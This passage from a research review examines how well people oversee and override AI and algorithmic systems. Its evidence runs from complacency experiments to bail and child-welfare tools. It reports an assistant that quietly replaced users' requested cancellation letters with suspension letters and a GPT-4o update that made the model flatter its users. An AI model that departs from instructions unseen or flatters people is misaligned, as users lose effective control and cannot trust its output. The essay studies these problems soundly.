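Participants who received the suspension letter could read it in full and ask for changes. If they said it should announce their exit, the assistant corrected it. Three-quarters still sent a letter that kept their investment pending. They rated the assistant as questioning their decision no more than people who had received the right letter did, and confidence did not detectably differ between the groups.

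The 75% figure probably overstates how many people sent a letter against their will. When Yang asked afterwards what they wanted, 34 of the 45 who had sent the suspension letter said they wanted to suspend. They may have changed their minds, or adopted the letter's position after sending it. Even among people whose assistant had obeyed them, 43% later preferred suspension, so many participants were evidently not very attached to cancelling. The clearest failures are the 11 cases, 18% of the group, in which people sent a suspension letter but said they still wanted to cancel.

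Yang measured the letters people sent, what they said they wanted and how confident they were, but did not use a scale for the sense of agency. The letters are a better measure of effective control than such a scale. Participants had a working override, but it did them little good because they didn't notice that they needed it, or didn't mind.

Under open resistance, by contrast, nobody sent the wrong letter, but many people sent nothing, even though repeating the instruction would have produced the letter immediately. Those who stopped may not all have lost control. A good colleague might also ask whether someone really wants to cancel, and some people would be glad of the question. But asking can be enough to stop people from doing what they had decided to do.

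Yang accepts that an earlier instruction can take priority over a later one, depending on whether the user authorised the assistant to hold them to it. Yang describes a public post by a programmer who wanted to learn, and so told an assistant at the start of a project never to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for complete code, the assistant refused, and the programmer was delighted. The person trying to stop gambling might want to give a video feed the same authority to hold them to an earlier decision.

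### Correcting an image before it exists

Yang recommends that assistants show users any important departure from their instructions before acting on it. Some image generators go further and show users how they have interpreted a request before making an image.

Wang and Pushkarna (2026), in *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates*, built such a system at Google DeepMind. If a user asks for a cat hosting a party for its bunny friends, the system draws an editable diagram of what it plans to include. Solid borders mark things the user mentioned, such as the cat, and dashed borders mark things the system has assumed, such as a patio. It also asks questions with three to five possible answers, plus a "You Decide" option that leaves the choice to the AI. The user can edit the final description before the system makes an image, story or video.

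The reasoning is that people who see a polished image tend to make small changes to it, even if they would have wanted something quite different. Correcting the assumptions first should let users start from their own idea.

Eight people, all from the researchers' own institution, tried the system for 30 minutes. They rated its effects from 1 (diminished) through 3 (preserved) to 5 (augmented).

| What participants rated | Average rating |
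|---|---|
| Sense of agency | 4.09 |
| Control | 3.89 |
| Ownership | 3.22 |
| Authorship | 2.75 |

People mostly felt more in control of the process, but they disagreed about whether the result was theirs. All eight said the questions gave them more agency than their current tools did. One participant, however, felt no ownership of the result because the system had offered options at every step, and by the end he wasn't sure it was what he had originally wanted. This resembles the complaint about the email system that turned writing into multiple-choice questions.

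The study can't show that correcting an image early is better than correcting it late. It had no comparison group, participants compared the system with other tools from memory, and they learned before the survey that the researchers wanted to know how the system affected their sense of agency. Wang and Pushkarna call their findings exploratory. They measured only participants' feelings, so we don't know whether the images came closer to what people had in mind.

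Another system from the same year shows users an editable list of requirements before it generates an image. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) suggests that this may have helped narrow the gap between what people intended and what they got. It also notes that users can correct a biased assumption only if they recognise it as one. If a request for a picture of a doctor produces the entry "male", a user who was already imagining a man will leave it unchanged.

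### Who can replace the model

Users can correct replies, conversations and stored preferences but still have no say over which model responds to them. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT's model choices. People who had spent months learning to work with GPT-4o, or who had become attached to it, could not keep it by changing a setting.

Many users protested, and within days OpenAI let paying users choose GPT-4o again. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had underestimated how much some people valued the model. About six months later, in February 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and that their feedback had been used to improve the personality of newer models.

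Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts from the protest. Some people had built GPT-4o into their work, and others had come to see it as a companion. Lai concludes that taking away the choice helped turn individual complaints into a collective protest about users' rights. These posts come from the people who cared most, so they can't show how the average user felt.

The protest gave users some effective control, since OpenAI would probably not have brought GPT-4o back without it. But they exercised that control by complaining publicly as customers, and the company could reverse its concession later. OpenAI also had sensible reasons for retiring the model, since keeping an old model running costs money and a model that people are attached to is not necessarily good for them. Someone who runs an openly released model on her own computer can keep it for as long as she likes, but most users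 of commercial chatbots don't have that option.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter its users. The company later said that it had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Users had therefore collectively helped to retrain the model, but no single rating made a noticeable difference, and probably few of the people who gave them wanted a model that flattered them. OpenAI decided how much the ratings counted and later chose to withdraw the update.

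### Do failed corrections teach people to give up?

Ineffective controls could make people helpless. A user who keeps pressing "Not interested" and keeps seeing the same videos may eventually learn that nothing she does makes a difference. Hiroto's students whose button did nothing had a similar experience. Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that users blame themselves also fits the 1978 theory of helplessness, in which people who blame a lasting fault of their own should recover more slowly.

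The feed studies don't show this happening, however. Mozilla reports that many people who were dissatisfied with YouTube's buttons tried to influence it in other ways, by using privacy tools or changing how they watched videos. ChatGPT users who lost GPT-4o organised a campaign. Someone who stops pressing a button that prevents 11% of unwanted recommendations may prefer to spend the time on something else. People who never touched a slider during 60 seconds of browsing hadn't had time to learn that it was useless.

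None of these studies gave people a failing control and then tested whether they would use a working one. The claim that failed corrections teach resignation is therefore untested for AI systems, though it is a reasonable prediction from laboratory research.

Experiments like Mozilla's could be a first test, because Mozilla compared controls that differed greatly in strength. If failure discourages people, those with the weakest button should gradually reject a smaller share of the unwanted videos they see. Click counts alone would be misleading, because people with a stronger button have fewer unwanted videos to reject. Even if the share fell, people might simply have learned, correctly, that the button does little. A better test would move them to a platform where the button works. If people who had given up on YouTube's "Not interested" button also ignored TikTok's, even after someone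 had shown them where it was and that it worked, that would look much more like learned helplessness.

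## Experiments on complacency and missed errors

Decades before people had to check a chatbot's work, researchers worried that factory operators and pilots would stop checking their machines because they were satisfied rather than resigned.

### The work that automation leaves behind

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial plant can make its operators more important but less able to do their job. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to people. An operator then has to watch the automatic system and take over if it fails.

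Taking over requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice overshoots and has to keep correcting. An operator who has spent years watching screens may have become a novice again, yet he has to take over just when something has gone wrong and he needs more skill than usual. He also lacks the feel for the plant's current state that manual operators sometimes built up by arriving 15 to 30 minutes before their shift.

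Bainbridge worried that automated plants depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills. A loan officer who has never judged an application without seeing the model's score is in the same position as those later operators.

Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention on something for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Companies also install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge calls this task impossible. It is more feasible for a loan officer who has information about an applicant that the model lacks.

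*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies the argument to AI agents and concludes that overseeing them weakens the abilities that oversight requires. This is plausible, but skills that fade over years are hard to study in a laboratory. Experimenters have mostly tested whether people stop checking for errors, which would happen sooner.

### Watching a computer watch the gauges

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, gave 24 adults three jobs at once in a simple flight simulator. Participants kept a target centred with a joystick, moved fuel between tanks, and supervised a computer that monitored four gauges. The gauges malfunctioned 16 times in every ten-minute block. The computer usually detected and fixed the fault. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had 10 seconds to notice the fault and press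 a key. Pressing the key returned the gauge's needle to the centre at once, so everybody could see that their override worked.

For some participants, the computer caught the same number of faults in every block, either 14 of 16 or 9 of 16. For others, it alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block. After the fourth block, people with the alternating computer caught more than 80% of the faults that it missed, while the detection rate of people with the unchanging computer stayed low. When the researchers turned off the computer's monitoring for the last 20 minutes, people who had used the unchanging computer improved but still did worse than the other group.

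*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the same pattern with 40 participants. After about 20 minutes, participants became substantially worse at detecting failures when the computer's reliability was constant. But when people had only the gauges to watch, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the computer's reliability varied.

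Rare errors, divided attention and long stretches of steady operation usually occur together at work, and these results help separate them. In these experiments, complacency appeared only when attention was divided, but steady operation also mattered. Parasuraman and colleagues borrowed an explanation from Ellen Langer, who had also studied the illusion of control. It holds that people form a fixed view of a device early on and don't revisit that view while the device keeps behaving the same way.

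In the 1992 experiment, people whose computer missed seven faults per block did not detect a significantly larger share of those faults than people whose computer missed two. But even the better computer missed one fault in eight, a rate that would be unacceptable in most commercial software. The half-hour limit on attention probably matters much more when a system fails only once a month.

The researchers told everyone to focus on the joystick and the fuel. People with the alternating computer still caught more faults than the rest, without doing significantly worse on the other tasks, although the average reliability was the same (about 72%). This suggests that the rest did not miss faults just because they were sensibly following instructions and leaving the faults to a computer that handled most of them. The researchers had also told everyone that the computer was not completely reliable,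 so a general warning did not prevent complacency.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. It also concluded that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. These conclusions are some of the best support for the harsh view of overrides, that people keep missing errors even after training and clear warnings. The single-task result counts against a strong version of that view, because people did well when they had nothing else to attend to.

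A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments compared systems that did more of the work with systems that did less. Greater automation was correlated with better performance when the system worked (0.51 on a scale from −1 to 1) and with worse performance after it broke down and people had to take over (−0.34). The correlation after breakdowns was −0.90 in experiments comparing systems that only analysed information with systems that also selected an action. This suggests that a bank should show its loan officers an analysis of an applicant's debts rather than a recommendation to refuse the loan.

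However, the evidence for that advice is thin. The −0.90 appears to rest on only two experiments. The analysis also ranked conditions by whether they differed significantly, so its correlations do not show how much people's performance fell. And it is easier to notice when a system stops working than when it starts giving wrong answers.

### Wrong answers that look right

A language model's mistakes can be hard to notice because the model often expresses no doubt when it is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), two raters scored 5,620 responses to questions, some of which left out necessary information. About 75% of the wrong answers contained no expression of doubt. Such expressions separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.56 on a standard measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Leaving out information raised the error rate from 39% to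 52%, but the models were not significantly more likely to express doubt when they were wrong. A reviewer who read closely only when the model sounded unsure would therefore skip most of its errors.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice errors in a coding agent's work. The researchers gave 36 participants Python programming tasks to do with the agent, and tracked their gaze, clicks and physiological signals. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made automated checks fail, and sometimes had a silent defect that the checks didn't catch.

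Participants readily caught the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, others never produced evidence that would have exposed the defect, and some had the evidence but misinterpreted it.

Complacency can explain why people didn't look, but not why they misread what they found. Participants who misread it may have lacked the skill to recognise the defect or the time to think about it. The experiment had no group that reviewed another person's code, so we don't know whether people would have caught the same defects in a colleague's work. The contrast between visible and silent failures fits the guarded view that people can use an override well if they can see where the system fails.

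Dissanayake and colleagues had first interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One described checking a system's work at the beginning, then letting it carry on once it seemed to be doing well. Another scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked. A third approved commands without caring what they were if the final result was right, and said this was a problem of discipline rather than awareness. Several realised they had been careless only after something went visibly wrong. One of them, for example, found that an AI had cited an article that did not exist.

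These users checked less when they were rushed or the stakes were low, and one ruled out using AI output directly for a high-value task. Some of this reduced checking is reasonable delegation. It becomes complacency only when errors are frequent or serious enough to justify the checks people skipped.

People can also notice that something is wrong and use it anyway. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), participants used a chatbot in whose answers researchers had planted plausible false information. They had a time limit but could check the answers with a search engine on the same screen. The researchers measured overreliance by how far the false information influenced participants' final work. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises the results for the 77 participants, who solved a quiz, summarised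 an article and planned a trip. Those who relied too much on the chatbot often copied whole paragraphs and skipped the initial step of understanding the task. Some hesitated over false information and then accepted it. A warning that makes people hesitate may therefore not be enough to make them override the AI.

### When review makes the results worse

Companies often depend on people to catch an AI system's mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied primarily on human evaluation. But a reviewer can also overrule the system when it is right, so human review does not always reduce errors.

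Suppose that the AI is wrong at a rate *e*, and that the reviewer catches a share *d* of its errors and wrongly overrules a share *f* of its correct outputs. If every justified override corrects the error, then

final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The first part is the errors the reviewer misses, and the second is the errors she adds. The table shows what happens to 1,000 outputs if the AI is wrong 5% of the time and the reviewer wrongly overrules 2% of its correct outputs.

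| Share of errors caught | Errors missed | Errors added | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 50 | 0 | 5.0% |
| 60% | 20 | 19 | 3.9% |
| 38% | 31 | 19 | 5.0% |
| 20% | 40 | 19 | 5.9% |

An attentive reviewer reduces the error rate by about a fifth. A reviewer has to catch more than 38% of the errors for the results to be better than with no review, so if she becomes complacent and catches only 20%, she makes them worse.

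The same reviewer becomes less useful as the AI improves. If the AI's error rate falls to 1% and she still wrongly overrules 2% of its correct outputs, the final error rate will be almost 2% even if she catches every AI error. To reduce errors overall, she would need to be more reluctant to overrule the system, which might look like complacency to someone who only counts her overrides.

The assumption that justified overrides correct the error is safe for a yes-or-no decision, because rejecting the wrong answer leaves the right one. It is less safe for code or text, because a reviewer can replace an error with something equally wrong. If the reviewer who catches 60% of errors fixes only half of those she catches, the final error rate is 5.4%, and review once again does more harm than good.

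The formula also counts all errors equally. A reviewer who adds several trivial mistakes but prevents one disaster may be well worth her salary.

The value of *d* is hard to know in advance. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that the most dangerous failures occur when human and AI errors are correlated, as when people defer uncritically to a wrong output. A loan officer might catch 60% of errors in a training exercise but only 20% of the model's actual errors, if the model tends to fail on applications that would also fool her. The amount of review a system needs is also hard to guess from its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed human review for 29.6% of its work and the other for 39.2%, about a third more.

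### Does having an override make people check less?

All the participants in the gauge experiments could correct the computer's mistakes, but many still missed them. An override therefore doesn't prevent complacency. But because everyone had an override, the experiments can't show that having one made people check less. An override could have that effect in several ways.

People may be more willing to use a system they can change. The experiments with adjustable forecasts support this well, since more participants chose a model when they could alter its answers. People who use a system more also encounter more of its errors. However, the experiments measured whether people adopted the model, and people can adopt a system and still check it carefully.

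People who help shape a result may also feel that it is theirs and become less inclined to doubt it. The experiment with the investment letters offers ambiguous support for this, since most people who sent the altered letter later said its contents were what they wanted. But some people who used an AI system for their own formal emails checked its drafts carefully because the emails mattered to them. A stake in the outcome seems to encourage checking, even if contributing to the text discourages it.

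Finally, the ability to override an AI may make people less watchful, because someone who expects to be able to fix a mistake later has less reason to look for it now. One user whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described remaining in control while deliberately paying less attention to tasks that were not worth the effort. This account fits that explanation, but it is one person's recollection, and the low stakes of the tasks could explain it just as well.

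Relying on an override in this way can be sensible if errors show up later and are easy to undo. A programmer, for example, can often restore yesterday's code. It is less sensible for the loan officer, because she can correct only the errors she notices, and wrongful refusals stay hidden from her.

Researchers could test this explanation by giving two groups the same AI system with the same errors and letting only one group reverse its decisions later. If that group opened fewer files before deciding, the ability to reverse a decision would be making people less careful. None of these experiments included that comparison.

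There is also evidence that control can lead people to rely on a system too little. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual control. She also cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work.

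Confidence in one's own ability can have a similar effect. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) gave 249 people logic problems with AI advice and found that those who overestimated their own performance relied on the advice too little. If an override makes people feel more competent, it might therefore make them overrule the system more often, including when it is right.

Greater acceptance is thus the best-supported explanation for why control increases reliance, and the insurance explanation is a reasonable guess. Studies have not yet shown that either mechanism makes people miss more errors.

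### Remedies and their costs

Experiments cited by He and colleagues tested three ways to keep people thinking: making them decide before they see the AI's advice, showing the advice only when they ask for it, and making them wait for it. These methods reduced overreliance more than simple explanations of the advice did.

If the loan officer decides first, she has to work through every file, including the 95% or so that the model would have got right. She may also become more attached to her own answer. Suppose deciding first raises the share of errors she catches from 20% to 60%, but also raises the share of correct outputs she wrongly overrules from 2% to 5%. The final error rate would then rise from about 5.9% to about 6.8%.

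But she would probably feel more in control. In the aircraft experiment, people felt most responsible for a manoeuvre when they had chosen the heading themselves. Asking for advice also gives her a choice, and being forced to wait would probably annoy her.

Another remedy is to plant errors so that reviewers stay alert. Bainbridge warned against artificially making a computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. In the 1992 gauge experiment, people whose computer missed more faults did not catch a larger share of those faults, which is another reason to doubt the remedy. But the interviews suggest that finding a clear mistake can make people more careful, although Dissanayake and colleagues could not say how long this lasts.

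Planted errors may be more useful for measuring attention than for improving it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends measuring the quality of oversight from people's behaviour. A bank could estimate *d* by planting a few fake applications with wrong recommendations and counting how many its officers catch. It would need to make the planted errors resemble the model's real ones, and to remove any fake applications that the officers missed. Officers might feel less control, because correcting a fake application changes nothing for any real applicant, and they might come to suspect that every obvious error is a test.

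Varying a system's reliability had the clearest benefit in the gauge experiments, but few companies would deliberately make a product less reliable at times. People might also find such a system stressful because they would not know how far to trust it. None of the gauge experiments reported how much control people felt, so the effect of varying reliability on that feeling is unknown.

A more practical way to vary the work is to let people do some of it themselves. Bainbridge suggested giving operators hands-on control for a short period in each shift, or practice on a simulator if that was unrealistic. A bank could withhold the model's recommendation on a few files each day, which would keep its officers in practice and show how well they judge applications alone. This would take more time and, if the model is better than they are, reduce accuracy on those files. It should increase the officers'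 sense of control, because they would make those decisions themselves.

Designers can also make errors easier to see. Bainbridge thought that automatic systems should fail obviously, and the coding experiment shows how much a visible failure helps. A general warning is a poor substitute because it applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help the user decide which one to check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* cites a randomised trial that, according to its title, found that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail.

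More specific lessons have had some success. He and colleagues cite an experiment in which a short lesson about a model's uneven performance reduced overreliance on the model for unfamiliar kinds of data. Their own tutorial showed people their mistakes on the logic problems. It helped people who had overestimated themselves use the AI's advice more appropriately, but it could have the opposite effect on people who had underestimated themselves, perhaps because they concluded that they were better than the AI. Giving a whole department the same lesson could therefore make some officers worse at judging when to follow AI advice, even as it helps others.

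Before people can be taught where a language model fails, someone has to find out. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) examined two datasets and found sizeable groups of questions on which a model was especially error-prone. They concluded that teaching people these patterns could work but would need better automated methods for discovering them. They also proposed testing whether users can predict when the model is likely to be wrong. A loan officer who could do that would know which files to open, and her override would give her more effective control without her having to check every file.

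## Professionals who may overrule an algorithm at work

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studies whether professionals override an algorithm when it is wrong. It uses data from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a software fault put wrong risk scores on some call screeners' screens. Creating such errors deliberately would have been unethical because the cases involved real children. The screeners had not been taught where the risk model failed, but they had learned the job before it was introduced.

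### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

A screener takes a call alleging abuse or neglect and decides whether the county should investigate. From August 2016 she also saw a risk score from 1 to 20. Two models estimated how likely each child was to be the subject of another call, and how likely the county was to remove the child from home. The screen showed the highest score for any child in the case. If a child scored 18 or more for removal, the software labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", but the screener could still decline to investigate if her supervisor approved.

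The models used county records on matters such as earlier child-welfare cases, criminal justice and public benefits. Some live database queries wrongly returned zeros, so a family with a long record could look as if it had none. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far too low or too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with what the screeners had seen and done. (A few differences had a more innocent cause, such as a case file that later named a different adult as the suspected perpetrator.)

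| What the screener saw | Recalculated score | Share of cases investigated |
|---|---|---|
| "Mandatory" label | All cases with the label | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label | Too low for the label | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | Higher than shown | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | The same or lower | About 30% |

Screeners were better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. They investigated cases that should have had a mandatory label about equally often whatever score they saw, even when the score for removal was more than 12 points too low. But the county still investigated more than half of the families who were wrongly given the label. Below the top range of scores, screeners treated cases with overestimated scores much like correctly scored ones.

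The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. An offer of services is another professional's judgment, not proof that a child was in danger, and these figures exclude the families that nobody visited.

The screeners may not have noticed that any score was wrong, since someone who ignored the scores and listened carefully to the calls would also have investigated more of the families at higher risk. But the screeners did not ignore the tool altogether. After it was introduced, the share of the highest-risk cases they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. They apparently gave some weight to both the score and their own information, which was enough to limit the damage.

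De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for this success. Screeners could see the correct history in the county's records, had time to check it, and had practised making these decisions without a score. The researchers could not test these explanations after the fact, and they wonder whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well. Bainbridge had the same worry about operators who never ran a plant by hand.

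### Bail judges and a working algorithm

The hotline study shows that people can make up for a broken score, but not that they can improve on one that works. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested the latter with about 60 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city.

*Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (NBER, 2024) examines judges who decide which defendants to release before trial. By law, they must release most people while limiting misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested again. An algorithm scores each defendant's risk and recommends release or detention, and judges may overrule it for any reason. They overruled 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

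Misconduct rates alone aren't enough to evaluate a judge's overrides, because a judge who releases fewer people will usually see less misconduct. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them miss court or commit new offences. The algorithm would have released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. If 14 of those would have done the same, the judge's overrides added two cases of misconduct.

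The judge detained some of the people whom the algorithm would have released, so nobody knows how those people would have behaved if released. The court's rota solves much of this problem because it assigns judges almost at random among people arrested at the same time and place, so different judges see similar defendants. Lenient judges release nearly everyone with a low score, so their cases show how those defendants behave after release. Angelova and colleagues used the relationship between judges' release rates and misconduct rates to estimate how much misconduct there would be if a judge released every defendant below a given score.

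In the study, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than chance. On average, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

These figures depend heavily on the estimates for detained defendants. If Angelova and colleagues had assumed only the best and worst possible behaviour by those defendants, the share of judges who did worse could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. However, the results were similar across several estimation methods and different definitions of misconduct.

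Better and worse judges overruled the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar in the algorithm's data, so a court could not have told them apart by counting overrides. They differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and ability to pay, while the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. They had about as much experience as the better judges but were much more likely to have worked in law enforcement.

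Judges may have had less useful information than the hotline screeners. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, without speaking to the defendant, whereas the screeners learned about each family from the call. The two studies also tested different things. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested whether screeners departed more from miscalculated scores. Angelova and colleagues tested whether judges' overrides did better than correctly calculated scores, a test the screeners might also have failed.

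### Recommendations that discriminate

An algorithm can also work as programmed and still treat people unfairly. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on whether professionals correct such unfairness. In the experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose whom to hire or lend to. Each had help from an AI system that the researchers had programmed to be either fair or discriminatory.

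The professionals followed the recommendations in 55% of cases, and Gaudeul and colleagues found that they were as likely to follow a biased system as a fair one. The centre's EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that a fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions but did not eliminate it. It concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

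The 55% figure does not necessarily mean that the professionals deferred to the system, since they might have chosen many of the recommended applicants anyway. That would also make the figure consistent with an earlier account by the EU Policy Lab (2024), in which overseers "largely ignored AI advice". But the equal rates do show that the professionals did not filter out the discriminatory advice.

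This may be too much to ask of someone who reviews one decision at a time. A loan officer who sees the model reject a woman's application can't tell from that file whether it would have approved a man with the same finances. The officer would need to compare many files, or run the same file twice with only the sex changed.

### Whether the skill behind an override fades

Reviewers also need to keep the skills that let them disagree with an algorithm. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the screen, but the doctor decides what to remove and has to find whatever the system misses.

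*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The centres then switched the system on or off at random by date. The paper compares 795 examinations from the three months before the system arrived with 648 unaided examinations from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

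Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such decline in Norway. The 13 doctors in the study performed 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the rates in the two countries are not directly comparable.

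| Doctors | Before AI | Using AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The middle column is a reason to doubt that AI caused all of the Polish decline. The doctors found fewer adenomas with AI than they had without it a few months earlier, although AI usually raises detection. Perhaps they had become so inattentive that the system couldn't make up for it, but something else may also have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres see patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. The patients in the second period may therefore have differed in ways that the researchers could not fully adjust for.

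The centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, as we would expect if their early results were partly luck. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find. The average number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination did not fall. Sánchez (2026), in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, calls the study's finding a "signal" that needs testing.

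The Norwegian study has weaknesses too, because some inexperienced doctors performed few examinations in the last stage and the results for experienced doctors do not rule out a modest decline. The Norwegian doctors were also tested after the AI had been removed, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss might be temporary.

If AI did cause the Polish decline, a loss of attention seems a better explanation than a loss of skill, because the doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience and had used the system for only about three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI may become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it.

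The difference affects the remedy. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, recommends periodic "AI-off" practice to preserve independent reasoning. But the Polish doctors already worked without AI in nearly half of their examinations, and detection fell in those examinations. Practice without AI may maintain a skill without making people pay attention.

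### What an override costs the person who uses it

A professional who notices an error and knows how to correct it may still leave it alone because correcting it has downsides for her.

Overriding an algorithm can take longer than agreeing with it. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research which found that time pressure and complex tasks increase overreliance. Suppose a bank expects a loan officer to decide 30 files in an eight-hour day, which gives her 16 minutes for each. If she has to write a 20-minute memo to override the algorithm but only has to click to agree, each memo takes more time than she has for another file, so she can either miss her target or agree more often.

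Limited resources can have a similar effect even without a formal target. Allegheny County investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it introduced the risk score, probably because it lacked the resources to investigate more. A screener who overrode a low score to have one family investigated was in effect taking up an investigator's time that another family might have needed.

Requiring professionals to justify overrides can prevent careless ones, but it usually makes disagreeing with the algorithm harder than agreeing. Hotline screeners needed a supervisor's approval to drop a case with a mandatory label, but not to follow the label. In the bail system, the court staff who prepared the reports needed a supervisor's approval to recommend departing from the algorithm. They recommended a departure in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favor of detention.

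A supervisor can also reverse the override. *Risk Assessment as Policy* examines a risk tool in US immigration detention that stopped recommending release in June 2017. The tool then recommended detention for many more people, but officers became only slightly more likely to override those recommendations. Their supervisors became more likely to overrule the officers' decisions to release people. This resembles the imaginary bank whose credit committee reverses its loan officers. The officers' behavior may have changed so little because they agreed with the tool, expected to be reversed or had given up.

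Fear of blame may be the biggest drawback. A judge who releases a defendant against the algorithm's advice may end up in the newspapers if the defendant commits a violent crime, but nobody will find out if she detains someone harmless. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They went back to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little, so the extra scrutiny did not noticeably improve their decisions.

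An algorithm can also protect judges who want to be lenient. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases with and without recommendations. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. In an earlier version of the paper, Albright suggested that the recommendations reduced judges' liability for mistakes.

A simple calculation shows how strongly blame could affect a loan officer. Suppose that correcting an error is worth 10 points to her, writing the memo costs 2, and a wrong override costs 30 in blame. If *p* is the chance that the model is wrong about a file, overriding it is worth her while only if

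10*p* − 30(1 − *p*) − 2 > 0, or *p* > 0.80

She should therefore follow the recommendation even when she is 75% sure that it is wrong. If the bank also penalizes her 30 points for following a wrong recommendation, overriding becomes worthwhile once *p* exceeds about 0.46. The button, the model and her skill are the same in both cases. With real loans, the right threshold also depends on the harm each kind of mistake does, but a bank that punishes only wrong overrides will get too few overrides.

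### Blame without power

People who follow the algorithm can still be blamed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the human operator absorbs moral and legal responsibility, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

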